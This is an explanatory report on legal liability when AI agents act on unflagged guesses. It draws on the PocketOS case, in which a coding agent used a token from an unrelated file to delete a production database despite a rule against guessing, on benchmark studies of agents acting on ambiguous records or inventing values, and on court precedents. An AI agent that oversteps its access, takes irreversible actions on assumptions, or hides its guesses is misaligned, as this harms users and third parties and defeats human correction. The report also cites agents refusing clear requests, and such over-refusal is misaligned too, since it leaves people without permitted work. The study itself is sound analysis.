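# Liability when an AI agent acts on guessed information it never flagged

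## What is an unflagged guess, and who might answer for it?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions, such as ordering, paying or deleting, to carry out a goal. The person who sets the goal seldom spells out everything the work will need. The agent can fill gaps in its instructions and data with assumptions and carry on, and often nobody learns of an assumption until something has gone wrong. Who pays for the harm then depends on the law of negligence, agency, product liability and contract. Judges and legislators developed these areas of law for careless people, human agents who overstep their instructions, faulty goods and broken promises. Few courts have applied them to AI agents, so lawyers writing on the subject often argue by analogy.

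### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day. PocketOS had contacted lawyers by then, so this is one side's version.

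The AI agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software that customers never see, when it hit a credential mismatch. It found an API token (a string of characters that lets a program give commands to an outside service) in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, the cloud company that stored PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume. The volume held both production data, which real customers were using, and the backups. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

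The AI agent had assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect staging only. The direct evidence is the text it generated when Crane later asked for an explanation, and such text is a doubtful guide to why software acted as it did. By Crane's account, the agent was also running under written rules, some from Cursor and some from PocketOS. One, written in capitals and with an expletive, was never to guess. Another forbade destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. Read literally, the rule against guessing covered a command to a cloud provider, but the git rule did not.

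At least part of the danger was documented. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee answering another customer quoted the company's API documentation, which already described this kind of deletion as permanent.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of them. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the recovery at two days, while Railway's chief executive told the ABC News reporter Mason Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that it took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. The recovery matters to any legal claim because damages depend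 on the loss that remains, which here would be mostly the outage and the emergency work.

Several companies were involved in those nine seconds. Anthropic is the model developer. The company behind Cursor is the vendor, the business that builds and supplies the AI agent. PocketOS is the deployer, the business that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions, and whoever at PocketOS gave it the task is the user. Railway, which ran the service that carried out the command, fits none of these roles. The car-rental businesses and their customers are third parties, meaning anyone else affected. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page lists PocketOS as both deployer and harmed party. That dual role is likely to be common, and a deployer in it can have a claim against its suppliers while its customers have a claim against it.

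There are grounds for blaming each of them. Crane blamed Railway most, for the missing confirmation, for the backups and for tokens that gave access to everything. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirming the command and the token but denying that broad access was the only option. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Crane also pointed to Cursor's documentation, which advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production environments. The American Bazaar reports that Anthropic had found in internal tests that the model sometimes used other people's access tokens. Many readers of Crane's post blamed PocketOS for giving an AI agent any route to live data.

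### What counts as an unflagged guess

An unflagged guess is a value or interpretation that an AI agent supplies without evidence and acts on without telling anyone who could have corrected it.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable test for "without evidence", borrowed from the logic of knowledge. Let σ be the set of all states of the world that fit what the AI agent has observed, and let φ be the set of states in which some claim is true. If every state in σ is also in φ, the observations establish the claim. If no state in σ is in φ, they refute it. Otherwise, the claim is open. Suppose a user asks to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", and the search displays one reservation but reports two matches. The claim that only one reservation fits is refuted, and which of the two the user meant is open. An AI agent that cancels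 the displayed reservation has guessed, as many of the models in the paper's tests did.

The formal test is probably stricter than the one a court would apply, because it treats even a claim that is 99% likely as still open. Reasonable people routinely act on strong probabilities, and nobody calls them careless. For legal purposes, "without evidence" is therefore better read as "without evidence on which a reasonable person would act", and how much evidence that takes will depend on what happens if the claim is false.

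Three similar failures raise different legal questions. One is a false answer in conversation. If a chatbot misstates a refund policy, the person who reads the answer decides what to do before any loss occurs. When an agent acts on a guess, there may be no such decision. *Never the Number* (2026), a paper on systems whose outputs people treat as fact, notes that a correct figure can later contradict a wrong one, but an executed action has already happened.

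Disobedience is a separate case, in which the AI agent acts against instructions that cover the point. PocketOS involved both disobedience and an unflagged guess, so it isn't a clean example of either. Even without the written rules, the deletion would have rested on an unflagged guess about what the volume contained. If the AI agent had seen a label reading "production" and deleted the volume anyway, it would have disobeyed without guessing.

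An unflagged guess differs from a plain error on complete data. If an AI agent has a guest list marked "nut allergy" and drops the entry while copying it, asking the user a question would not have prevented the mistake, because the agent already had the information. When an agent guesses, somebody could usually have supplied the missing fact if asked, and much of the legal argument is about whether the agent should have asked.

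### The three courses open at a gap

An AI agent that lacks a fact it needs can look it up, ask the user, or act on a guess and disclose it. Zhao and colleagues turn these options into a standard for engineers. An action is allowed only if every claim it rests on is settled by observation, answered by the user when the agent raises it, or disclosed to the user while the action can still be undone. No court has adopted this standard.

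Whether an agent should ask the user or look something up depends on who holds the missing fact. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates gaps on the user's side, such as what a traveller means by a "later" flight, from gaps on the world's side, such as which flights have seats. Only the user can fill the first kind. The agent should look up the second, because asking about it wastes the user's time. Across 19,022 steps from a benchmark of simulated customer-service work, 89.1% of the missing information was on the world's side. The paper's system tells the two apart by generating several readings of what the user wants and predicting the next action under each. If the readings lead to different actions, the system asks the user. If the next action is uncertain even under a single reading, it runs a check.

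Zhao and colleagues prove that an AI agent can't always find out by looking whether more than one record matches. If everything it may read looks the same whether one record matches or two, then no agent, however capable, can act less often when there are two matches than when there is one, unless it first asks a question. Some search tools create this situation by returning the first match and giving no sign of others. Among the general-purpose lookup tools in their sample that cap their results, about two in five gave no sign that more records existed. Some responsibility for a guess may therefore belong to whoever built the tool.

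An AI agent escalates when it stops before acting, asks a person about the open point, and waits for the answer. The third course relies instead on a flag, a message that names the particular assumption and arrives while someone can still correct it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, explains that naming an assumption matters because people can then review and challenge it, whereas a hidden assumption makes a system's grasp of a situation look stronger than it is. A standing notice that the system may make mistakes does not serve this purpose, because it is not tied to any particular action and gives the reader nothing specific to check.

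Disclosure also works only if someone can reverse the action, and here that depended on the cloud provider. Before the PocketOS incident, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Disclosing a guess even a second later would have changed nothing, so an AI agent using the API could only look or ask beforehand. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

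### An invented example: lunch for 40

PocketOS is a poor case for comparing legal rules because many things failed at once and nobody was physically hurt. A simpler hypothetical case isolates the guess.

An event company lets its clients give tasks to an AI agent, which places orders with suppliers in the company's name. The user, an office manager at one client, tells the agent to order lunch for 40. The caterer's online form requires an entry under "allergies". The user has said nothing about allergies, and the agent has no guest records to search. It enters "none" and reports only that lunch is booked. The bill is $1,200. One guest has a nut allergy, eats a dish containing nuts and suffers $60,000 of harm in treatment costs, lost earnings and pain.

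The event company is the deployer, and the business that sold it the AI agent is the vendor, which may have built the product on another company's model. The caterer and the guest are third parties. The caterer cannot tell a guessed "none" from an answer that somebody had checked with all 40 guests, so the kitchen has no reason to ask again. The AI agent could not have looked up the allergies in this case, but asking would have taken only one message. It could also have placed the order and told the user that the allergy entry was an assumption, which could still have been corrected until the kitchen began to cook. If the form accepted free text, the agent could have alerted the caterer too by entering "not known, please check with the client".

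### The bodies of law

The guest cannot sue the AI agent because it has no legal personality, so responsibility has to fall on a person or a company. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) takes the point about legal personality from a statement on English law that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, published in July 2026. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that judges have adopted earlier ones.

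The litigator David Partida opens Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law* with the PocketOS case and writes that US courts' answers so far have "consistently run toward the deploying entity". This is his interpretation of limited case law. The rulings he mentions concern matters such as biased or mistaken classification, and some only let claims go forward, including claims against developers. None involves an AI agent that filled a gap in its instructions.

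In negligence, the guest must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Compensation covers injury and property damage, but covers pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that results from neither, only in exceptional cases. The guest's $60,000 claim is therefore of an ordinary kind, while a rental firm would find it difficult to recover for lost Saturday trade.

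Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, called principals, and its main question is whether the human agent had authority to act. It mostly settles who is bound by a deal, here whether the event company owes the caterer $1,200, and whether a human agent who overstepped must compensate the principal for the loss. An AI agent is not a person, so these rules apply to it by analogy. A related rule makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's statement that, in English law, this rule does not extend to an AI system as such.

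Product liability lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective product, often without proving carelessness. The defect may be in the design or in missing warnings. The claim covers injury and damage to other property, but seldom pure economic loss, and it applies only to a "product" in the legal sense. The Taskforce's view is that in England this kind of strict liability will typically apply only where the AI is part of a tangible object, which would exclude ordering software that runs in a browser.

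Contract law enforces what the parties promised each other and is the natural way to recover purely financial loss, subject to any caps and exclusions they agreed. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* observes of the earlier draft that the chain of contracts will matter most in many commercial disputes. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that loses millions in sales because an AI system underestimated Christmas demand. Whether the retailer, the application's supplier or the model's developer bears that loss may depend on who contracted with whom, and on what terms. The guest at the lunch signed no contract with the event company, the vendor or the model developer, so they must rely on negligence or product liability to recover the $60,000.

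## How often do AI agents guess without saying so?

Test results on guessing can matter to both negligence and product liability claims. In negligence, a defendant is generally liable only for the kind of harm a reasonable person would have foreseen. Once researchers have published a failure, a vendor or deployer will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. In product liability, many American courts expect a claimant who alleges a design defect to point to a reasonable safer alternative. If changing one feature of a system leads to fewer wrong actions in an experiment, that result is evidence of such an alternative, provided the change does not make the system much less useful.

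No single rate answers the question. Researchers build these tests around gaps in the information, so a result of 50% means that AI agents guessed in half of the runs that contained a gap. That figure can't be applied to ordinary work, where many tasks have no serious gap and many guesses turn out right. Comparisons between two designs, or between older and newer models, are more reliable than the absolute figures.

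### The look-or-ask standard

The most informative experiments are those of Zhao and colleagues, who state their look-or-ask standard as a formula. Let Π(u) be the claims that the user's request u takes for granted. With σ again standing for the states of the world that fit the agent's observations, the requested action is "licensed" if and only if, for every claim φ in Π(u),

σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Q ∩ V, or φ ∈ D.

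The condition σ ⊆ φ holds when the observations establish the claim. Q is the set of claims the agent has raised with the user as open questions. V is the set of claims the user has then decided in favour of the action, or has let stand by authorizing it anyway. To qualify through the user's decision, a claim must be in both Q and V, so an agent that asks a question and goes ahead without a useful answer does not meet this condition. D is the set of claims the agent has told the user about while someone can still undo the action. The action is unlicensed if even one claim meets none of these conditions.

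Zhao and colleagues compare their standard with an American agency-law rule about instructions that a human agent could read in two ways. Their standard does not account for the burden of checking, so the AI agent must look or ask however unlikely a second reservation is and however little depends on the action.

### When a search shows, counts or hides a second record

The main experiment used 16 short tasks, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. Each AI agent had tools for searching, opening a record and taking one irreversible action, and its standing instructions described only its role. Two records fitted the request equally well, so under the standard the agent should not have acted. Zhao and colleagues varied what the search returned and ran each agent 80 times per condition. They tested 36 earlier agents from many vendors. In October 2026 they also tested Claude Opus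 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the newest Claude and GPT models they could get.

| What the search returned | Runs in which earlier agents acted | Earlier agents that acted in more than half of their runs | Runs in which the newest models acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record (no gap) | 80% | 33 of 36 | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 32 of 36 | 93–100% |
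| One of two matches; only the tool's description mentions the limit | 84% | 32 of 36 | 38–81% |
| One of two matches, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 29 of 35 | 3–14% |
| One of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 23 of 36 | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 6 of 36 | 0% |

The most awkward result for anyone defending an earlier agent is that the search had reported two matches, yet the agents acted on the visible one in more than half of the runs. Most of them could state the number of matches correctly in a separate test. Several models mentioned the number in their reasoning text in at least 85% of the runs in which they went on to act.

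Agents could find a second record with one more search. Earlier agents that opened it acted in 8% of runs, compared with 74% for those that didn't. The agents chose whether to open it, so part of the difference may come from some agents being more cautious in general. Comparing runs of one model, gpt-oss-120b, at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that someone chooses, reduces this problem. Raising the effort from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the second record from 8% to 95%, and reduced the share in which it acted from 95% to 3%. It still acted in almost every run that had only one match.

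A short written instruction to stop and ask if several records fitted, or if a record contradicted the user, also helped. It cut the rate at which agents acted after a count from 54% to 9%. Its value as an easily adopted safer design is limited, because 16 of the 36 agents given it acted in at most a quarter of runs even when there was only one record and nothing to ask about. Only seven became selective, acting reliably on one record and much less on two. A claimant would have to show which kind of agent the defendant had.

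The newest models did much better when there was a clear sign of a second record. They opened every record the count pointed to and never acted when two matched. With no sign, they acted about as often as when there was only one record. It's hard to call that a careless guess, because the tool that hid the second match had the same description as the tool that returned every match. A careful person relying on that description would probably have made the same mistake.

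What the user says also affects how often agents act. In another set of tasks, the user asked for an action and gave a false reason, such as that a folder was empty when its record showed one item. Among the 27 earlier agents that usually acted when the reason was true, stating the false reason lowered the rate of acting from 67% to 28%, apparently because it gave them a claim to check. In the reservation tasks, adding a claim that there was only one match had the opposite effect. Among the 18 agents that acted reliably on a single record, it raised the rate of acting after a count of two from 65% to 78%. Earlier agents seem to have checked claims about a record they had opened but trusted claims about records they had not opened.

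### Changing the wrong customer's account

A wrong booking in a test with one-sentence instructions does not closely resemble a commercial loss, so Zhao and colleagues then used tau-bench, an existing benchmark that simulates customer service with written company policies. Its retail shop has a tool that looks up a customer by name and zip code and returns the first match, even if others exist. No two of the 500 customers in the original data share both details, so the benchmark could not expose this weakness. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks.

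When the tool returned the newly added customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong customer's account in 23% of conversations, or 26% when the simulated user could give a street address if asked. In about 18% of conversations, they made the wrong change without questioning the account at all. They also revealed some of the other customer's data in more than 90% of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did little better, making 18 wrong changes in 80 conversations, because this lookup didn't show how many customers matched, so they had no count to follow up.

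The two newest models made 14 wrong changes even after questioning the account, including some in runs where a note warned that other users might match. In ten cases, the model went ahead after a reply that did not distinguish between the two customers. In the other four, the user told the model to continue with an account it had described as verified.

Several repairs worked, but with different drawbacks. When the lookup returned every match, the newest models made no wrong changes, and the earlier agents' silent wrong changes fell to about 1% of conversations. But the earlier agents then read both profiles and revealed the other customer's data in 30–39% of conversations. Masking part of each address cut those leaks, but the agents read the masked addresses aloud so the user could choose, which revealed the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations the researchers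 could check.

A check on the server removed the harm. If two customers matched, the tool withheld both accounts until the agent supplied a street address that fitted one of them. There were no wrong changes or leaks, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. The design guarantees no wrong changes or leaks if the user is truthful and knows the street, so the more informative result is that the check didn't measurably reduce task completion. A shop would still need proper authentication, because anyone who knows the address could pass the check.

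This is good evidence that a safer alternative exists for the lookup tool, but the AI agent's vendor may not control that tool. The researchers also tried a cruder fix, combining the note about other matches with a policy sentence saying that a name and zip code were not enough to identify the customer. This prevented wrong changes by the newest models only because they stopped making changes at all. Even when only one customer matched and the user knew the street, they completed 2 of 80 tasks, down from 67.

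It is less clear how often real lookups hide a namesake. In a survey of 418 tools, Zhao and colleagues found only four that clearly return one match where several records can share the search term, and three of those belonged to benchmarks. Outside benchmarks, 85 tools cut off their results without indicating it, but 79 of them return at least ten records, which is enough to reveal one namesake. In 73 of the 85, the underlying service did report that more records existed, but the tool's code discarded that information.

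### Telling the user while the action is still reversible

Disclosure is the least demanding way to meet the look-or-ask standard, because the agent can act first and tell the user afterward. Zhao and colleagues tested whether 13 earlier agents would do this when the action was reversible and they had a tool to restore the record. Twelve of the agents acted after seeing a count of two matches. Of those, 11 told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted, so users often would not have known that the record might need restoring. Some agents also acted more often when the action was reversible than when it was permanent.

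That test did not include the newest models. When cancellation was permanent, one earlier model, Qwen3.5-27B, mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after cancelling the booking. Such a message is honest, but it comes too late to be a flag because nobody can still correct the mistake.

### Gaps that only a person can fill

In the reservation tasks, a search could reveal the problem. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, studied gaps whose answers were nowhere in the agent's files. They planted three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each gap was a missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirement. One query, for example, asked for "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop had to be. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who gave the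 answer only if the question was aimed at a planted gap.

The scoring penalizes silence and pestering alike. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that hit a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the questions resolve. The score combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

An agent can't earn a good Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent asks 50 questions, four of which each address a different gap. Recall is 80%, precision is 8%, and Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%.

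With all the information supplied, the four models tested solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the software tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 5–39% of the database tasks and 1–9% of the software tasks. These percentages come from the results table in Trinh and colleagues, which differs from the paper's headline range (a fall from 75–89% to 4–24%) and from some figures in its text. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best recall, 61% on database tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex had the worst, 14% on the same tasks. Newer models have appeared since April 2026, including the ones that did so well with a visible count, so the figures are better evidence of what was foreseeable in the spring than of what agents do now.

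The benchmark is also harsher than most work because its designers kept only gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or by a lucky guess, and a task failed unless the agent resolved all of them. In an ordinary office, a sensible default is often right. Two findings still matter despite that difference. When Opus 4.6 saw only the task description and could not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%, so most gaps became visible only after work began. A deployer who checks the instructions carefully at the start will miss many of them. In 45% of the database failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, the same model submitted an answer after writing in its reasoning that it was stuck.

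Training can improve this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a gap in the information, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. On tasks held back from training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database work also improved its questions on software work, and vice versa. Results from one model and 30 held-back tasks per field do not prove that every developer could have done the same at reasonable cost, but they weaken the argument that silent guessing is inherent to language models.

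Newer models still had trouble in a planning benchmark by Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*. Its 43 tasks involved jobs such as routing vans or assigning nurses. A simulated operator knew facts that the agent's records lacked, for instance that one vehicle had to be back by 10:00 that day. For each hidden fact, the researchers calculated the loss from not knowing it:

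Each plan has a worst-case loss, which is the larger of its loss if the fact holds and its loss if it does not. Δ is the smallest worst-case loss among all plans.

If Δ is zero, the same plan is best whatever the answer, so the question is pointless. A large Δ means any plan made without the answer can go badly wrong. The researchers paired many important facts with similar-sounding ones that made no difference, such as a required return time for another vehicle that the best plan already met.

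When facts were missing, the four models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when the models had every fact at the start. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate with facts missing. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the decoys, so their questions barely favoured useful facts over decoys. On one group of large problems, Sol averaged 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

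Not all of those failures were careless. Some of the records were out of date, and an agent that relies on a plausible record has more excuse than one that makes up a value. The operator also refused to answer broad questions such as "any other constraints?", which a real colleague might well have answered. Still, the agents had been warned in their instructions that their first plan would count.

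Tang and colleagues had 19 volunteers play the operator. After the agent presented a wrong plan, 43% of the volunteers' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from a default simulated operator. Tests with simulated users may therefore overstate how well people will correct a bad guess, even when the agent presents its plan for approval.

### Inventing a value for a required field

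The lunch order involved a form with a compulsory allergy entry. *System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) is the closest laboratory counterpart. It tested AI agents that operate medical-imaging and biomedical software, and 174 of the requests left out a value the software required. Nine language models, each run locally with its reasoning mode on and off, invented the missing value in up to 62.1% of those requests. The most accurate set-up did so in 27.6%. Often the models did not call the software at all, so no action followed. They identified the right tool and reported that the value was missing in at most 5.7% of cases.

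In the wider test, 5.5–19.7% of calls contained at least one invented value. Most of these values were settings, file paths or options the user had never mentioned. Some may have been harmless, but in a multi-step analysis every later step builds on them.

Tzanis and Klontzas propose a design in which the agent never writes a value freely. Ordinary code turns the user's request and the tool's specification into multiple-choice questions, and a model picks from the options. If a required value is missing, the code leaves the field empty and shows the user a fixed prompt for it. Six versions of this design handled 86.2–93.7% of the incomplete requests correctly, but each still got two to six of them wrong by using another value from the request. On the main test, where requests were either complete or outside what the tools could do, the best version got 93.9% entirely right, compared with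 91.3% for the best language-model agent.

An agent built this way should have left the allergy field on the caterer's form blank and asked the office manager. The evidence is limited because the researchers were testing their own design, and they compared it with models small enough to run on one graphics card and given no added instruction to ask. Still, accuracy did not suffer in that direct comparison, which counters the usual objection that a proposed safety feature would have spoiled the product.

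### The cost of asking too much

An AI agent that asks about everything is not very useful. In Zhao and colleagues' reservation tests, some earlier agents often did not act even when only one record matched and the request left nothing to clarify. Mistral Large 3 acted on only 8% of these clear requests, and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23%.

Asking for missing information is harder when one person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this problem mathematically. Each agent lacks one fact, and in each period it can search for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and keep working while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. The goal is to minimize the total cost of delay, searches, interruptions and answers.

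Take an agent that has finished its other work and is waiting for a reply. One more search is worthwhile if

q × (η + w/a) > c.

Here q is the chance that the search succeeds, η is the loss from taking up the person's time with a question, w is the loss from each period of delay, a is the chance that the person is available in a given period, and c is the loss from searching. If η and w are both 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, a successful search avoids a loss of 3, so the agent should keep searching while its chance of success exceeds one in 30. Each failed search lowers that chance because it makes the records less likely to contain the fact.

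Answering one agent's question also delays the answer to another's. Suppose two agents are both stuck until they hear from a person who is available half the time, and each period of delay loses 4 units of value on one task and 1 on the other. The person should first answer the question about the task that loses 4. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, which loses 2 units.

Wang and colleagues compared several rules on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Always asking without searching did 30.9% worse than the best possible policy on average. The gap was 6.3% when the person was always available and 60.1% when the person was available a quarter of the time. Searching once before asking did worse overall, at 43.1%, because it often delayed a question that the person could have answered at once. Asking few questions is therefore a poor sign of good design. An agent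 with other work to do should sometimes ask earlier, because it can keep working while it waits. The lunch agent, for example, could have sent the allergy question and compared menus in the meantime.

In the model, however, the agents never act on a guess, and every answer is correct. The model can measure the delay and interruption a question causes, but not the harm it would have prevented.

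## How have courts treated earlier machines that acted on wrong or assumed data?

Businesses and governments let machines act on bad data long before language models existed, and some of the people harmed sued. None of the rulings below concerns an AI agent. In the oldest cases, a computer lacked a fact that somebody in the company knew. Later systems replaced missing facts with assumptions that a person had chosen in advance, such as a fixed price or an even spread of income over a year. Nobody chooses an AI agent's guess in advance. When the lunch agent enters "none" under allergies, for example, it isn't following a rule the vendor wrote for that box. The old rulings are therefore most useful where the judges' reasons did not depend on a person having chosen the output.

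### Blaming the computer

In *Ford Motor Credit Co. v. Swarens* (1969), a finance company repossessed a Kentucky man's car even though he had kept up his payments and shown its collectors the cancelled cheques as proof. The company blamed a computer error. Kentucky's highest court answered that people feed data to a computer and interpret its output, and that trust in the machine was hardly a defence when the company had had obvious and repeated chances to avoid the error. The same reasoning would apply to a deployer whose staff hear that an AI agent has guessed wrong and do nothing. It is less useful when nobody saw any sign of the guess before the harm, as is usual with an unflagged guess.

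An American insurer then tried a more careful version of the excuse. Alfred Bockhorst's State Farm car policy had lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on Saturday 4 October, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local representative and told him about the accident. The representative collected the cheque from the post office at about 1 p.m. and forwarded it to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had collected the cheque. The computer there had no data on either, and it issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, before the accident.

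State Farm argued that it had never knowingly given up its right to refuse cover. It claimed that its payments division had learned of the accident only after the payment was in the computer and could not be removed. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held the company to the policy, writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." State Farm's claims staff had known about the accident since the Monday, four days before the notice went out, and the judges treated what one department knew as known to the whole company. The result was also avoidable, since State Farm conceded that nobody would have entered the payment if the representative had reported the accident, and that the policy would have restarted at the right time if he had stated that time.

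The 12:01 start closely resembles an unflagged guess, because the system had no evidence of when the payment arrived and filled in a time anyway. The rule about shared knowledge also applies well to AI agents. If somebody on the event company's sales desk had received an email about a guest's nut allergy, the company could hardly defend itself by arguing that its ordering agent had no access to the inbox. The rule wouldn't help the guest if nobody in the company knew about the allergy.

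The court also reasoned that a computer operates only on the information and directions its programmers supply. The vendor of an AI agent could argue, with some justification, that this no longer describes its product. That argument would not have helped State Farm, because the judges relied on errors by staff who failed to pass facts on. But the dispute was over whether Kansas law required an insurer to honour a policy it had issued, so Bockhorst did not have to prove that State Farm had been careless toward a stranger, as the lunch guest would.

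### An invented price in an empty market

The closest precedent for a machine that fills a gap in its data comes from cryptocurrency trading. A company called B2C2 ran software that set its prices from the 20 best orders on an exchange belonging to Quoine, a Singapore company. The software would stop if there were too few orders to calculate a price. Its main designer, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen, therefore made it add a "deep price" of his own so that it always had a figure to use. For sales of ether, he eventually lowered this price to 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 regularly placed orders at the deep price, but nobody took them in a normal market.

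On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but neglected to update the program that placed most of the orders on its own exchange. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. No error message appeared, because the alerts were off. Six days later, so few orders remained that Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which by then was the price B2C2 had invented.

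Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have fetched about 12 bitcoin at the earlier rate. One of the two customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but Quoine's system had no check for whether it held enough and sold 3,000 in its name. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held by four judges to one that Quoine had broken its contract, which described a filled order as irreversible. A notice on Quoine's website about cancelling trades made at an "aberrant value" was not part of the contract. Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to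 have known, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

The programs traded with each other in the middle of the night, so no human on either side knew about the trades as they happened. The majority therefore looked to the programmer's knowledge. They asked whether Boonen, when he put in the deep price, knew or should have known that only somebody acting under a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he wasn't. He had wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something very unusual happened, and he had thought a sale at that price unlikely. His knowledge counted up to the moment of the trade, so he could not have relied on an innocent design if he had learned of the problem later and left the program running to exploit it.

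The majority also doubted that the customers had been mistaken about the price. In its view, they had wrongly assumed that Quoine's platform would work.

B2C2 was therefore entitled to its bargain, even though its software had supplied the invented price. Quoine, whose system had failed without an alert, had to pay damages, but the trial judge had left the amount to be decided later. The courts did not have to decide whether 10 bitcoin was a careless choice, because under Singapore law the parties to a contract do not owe each other a duty of care.

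Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, began from the point that any human would have seen that something had gone badly wrong. Someone at B2C2 noticed at 6:15 the next morning and sent Quoine a message headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought a court could also object to a party trying to keep the benefit of a mistake after discovering it. The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human check that both sides had chosen to do without.

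The judges' method in the B2C2 case is hard to apply to an AI agent. They stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so they could trace a trade back to the reasons of the programmer who wrote the rule. If a language model makes up a price, no person chose it, so a court has no one's reasons to examine.

Some of the majority's reasoning applies more easily to AI agents. The majority did not expect programmers to predict the exact details of a mistake and asked only about its type. A deployer who has already seen its AI agent invent prices knows the type, even if it can't predict the next invented price. Because knowledge counts up to the moment of the contract, a deployer who watches an agent win absurd bargains and leaves it running would be in a weaker position than Boonen was.

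Under this doctrine, a party can get out of a contract because of its own mistake only by proving what the other side knew about the mistake. Suppose the office manager had asked for lunch for "everyone", and the AI agent had ordered 400 meals for an office of 40. If somebody at the caterer noticed the mistake and kept quiet, the event company might not have to pay. If the caterer's software accepted the order automatically, nobody at the caterer would have known about the mistake, and on the majority's approach the contract would probably stand.

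English law may be stricter still. The Singapore Court of Appeal read the English authorities as suggesting, on balance, that English courts have no wider power to set a contract aside for one side's mistake. The mistaken party would then have to show that the other side actually knew of the mistake. The judges also drew on a 2007 English High Court decision about software that issued insurance policies automatically. The insurers had to honour those policies even if nobody at the company yet knew about them.

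In that case, however, the insurers had set the criteria in advance. The traders in Singapore had likewise accepted whatever their programs did, at least "within the ambit of their programmed parameters". A deployer can set a spending limit for an AI agent but can seldom list the values it may assume, so a court would have to decide what counts as a parameter.

### Averaged incomes in Australia and Michigan

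B2C2's software offered its invented price to anyone willing to pay it. In two government benefit systems, officials treated an assumed figure as a fact about a person and demanded money based on it.

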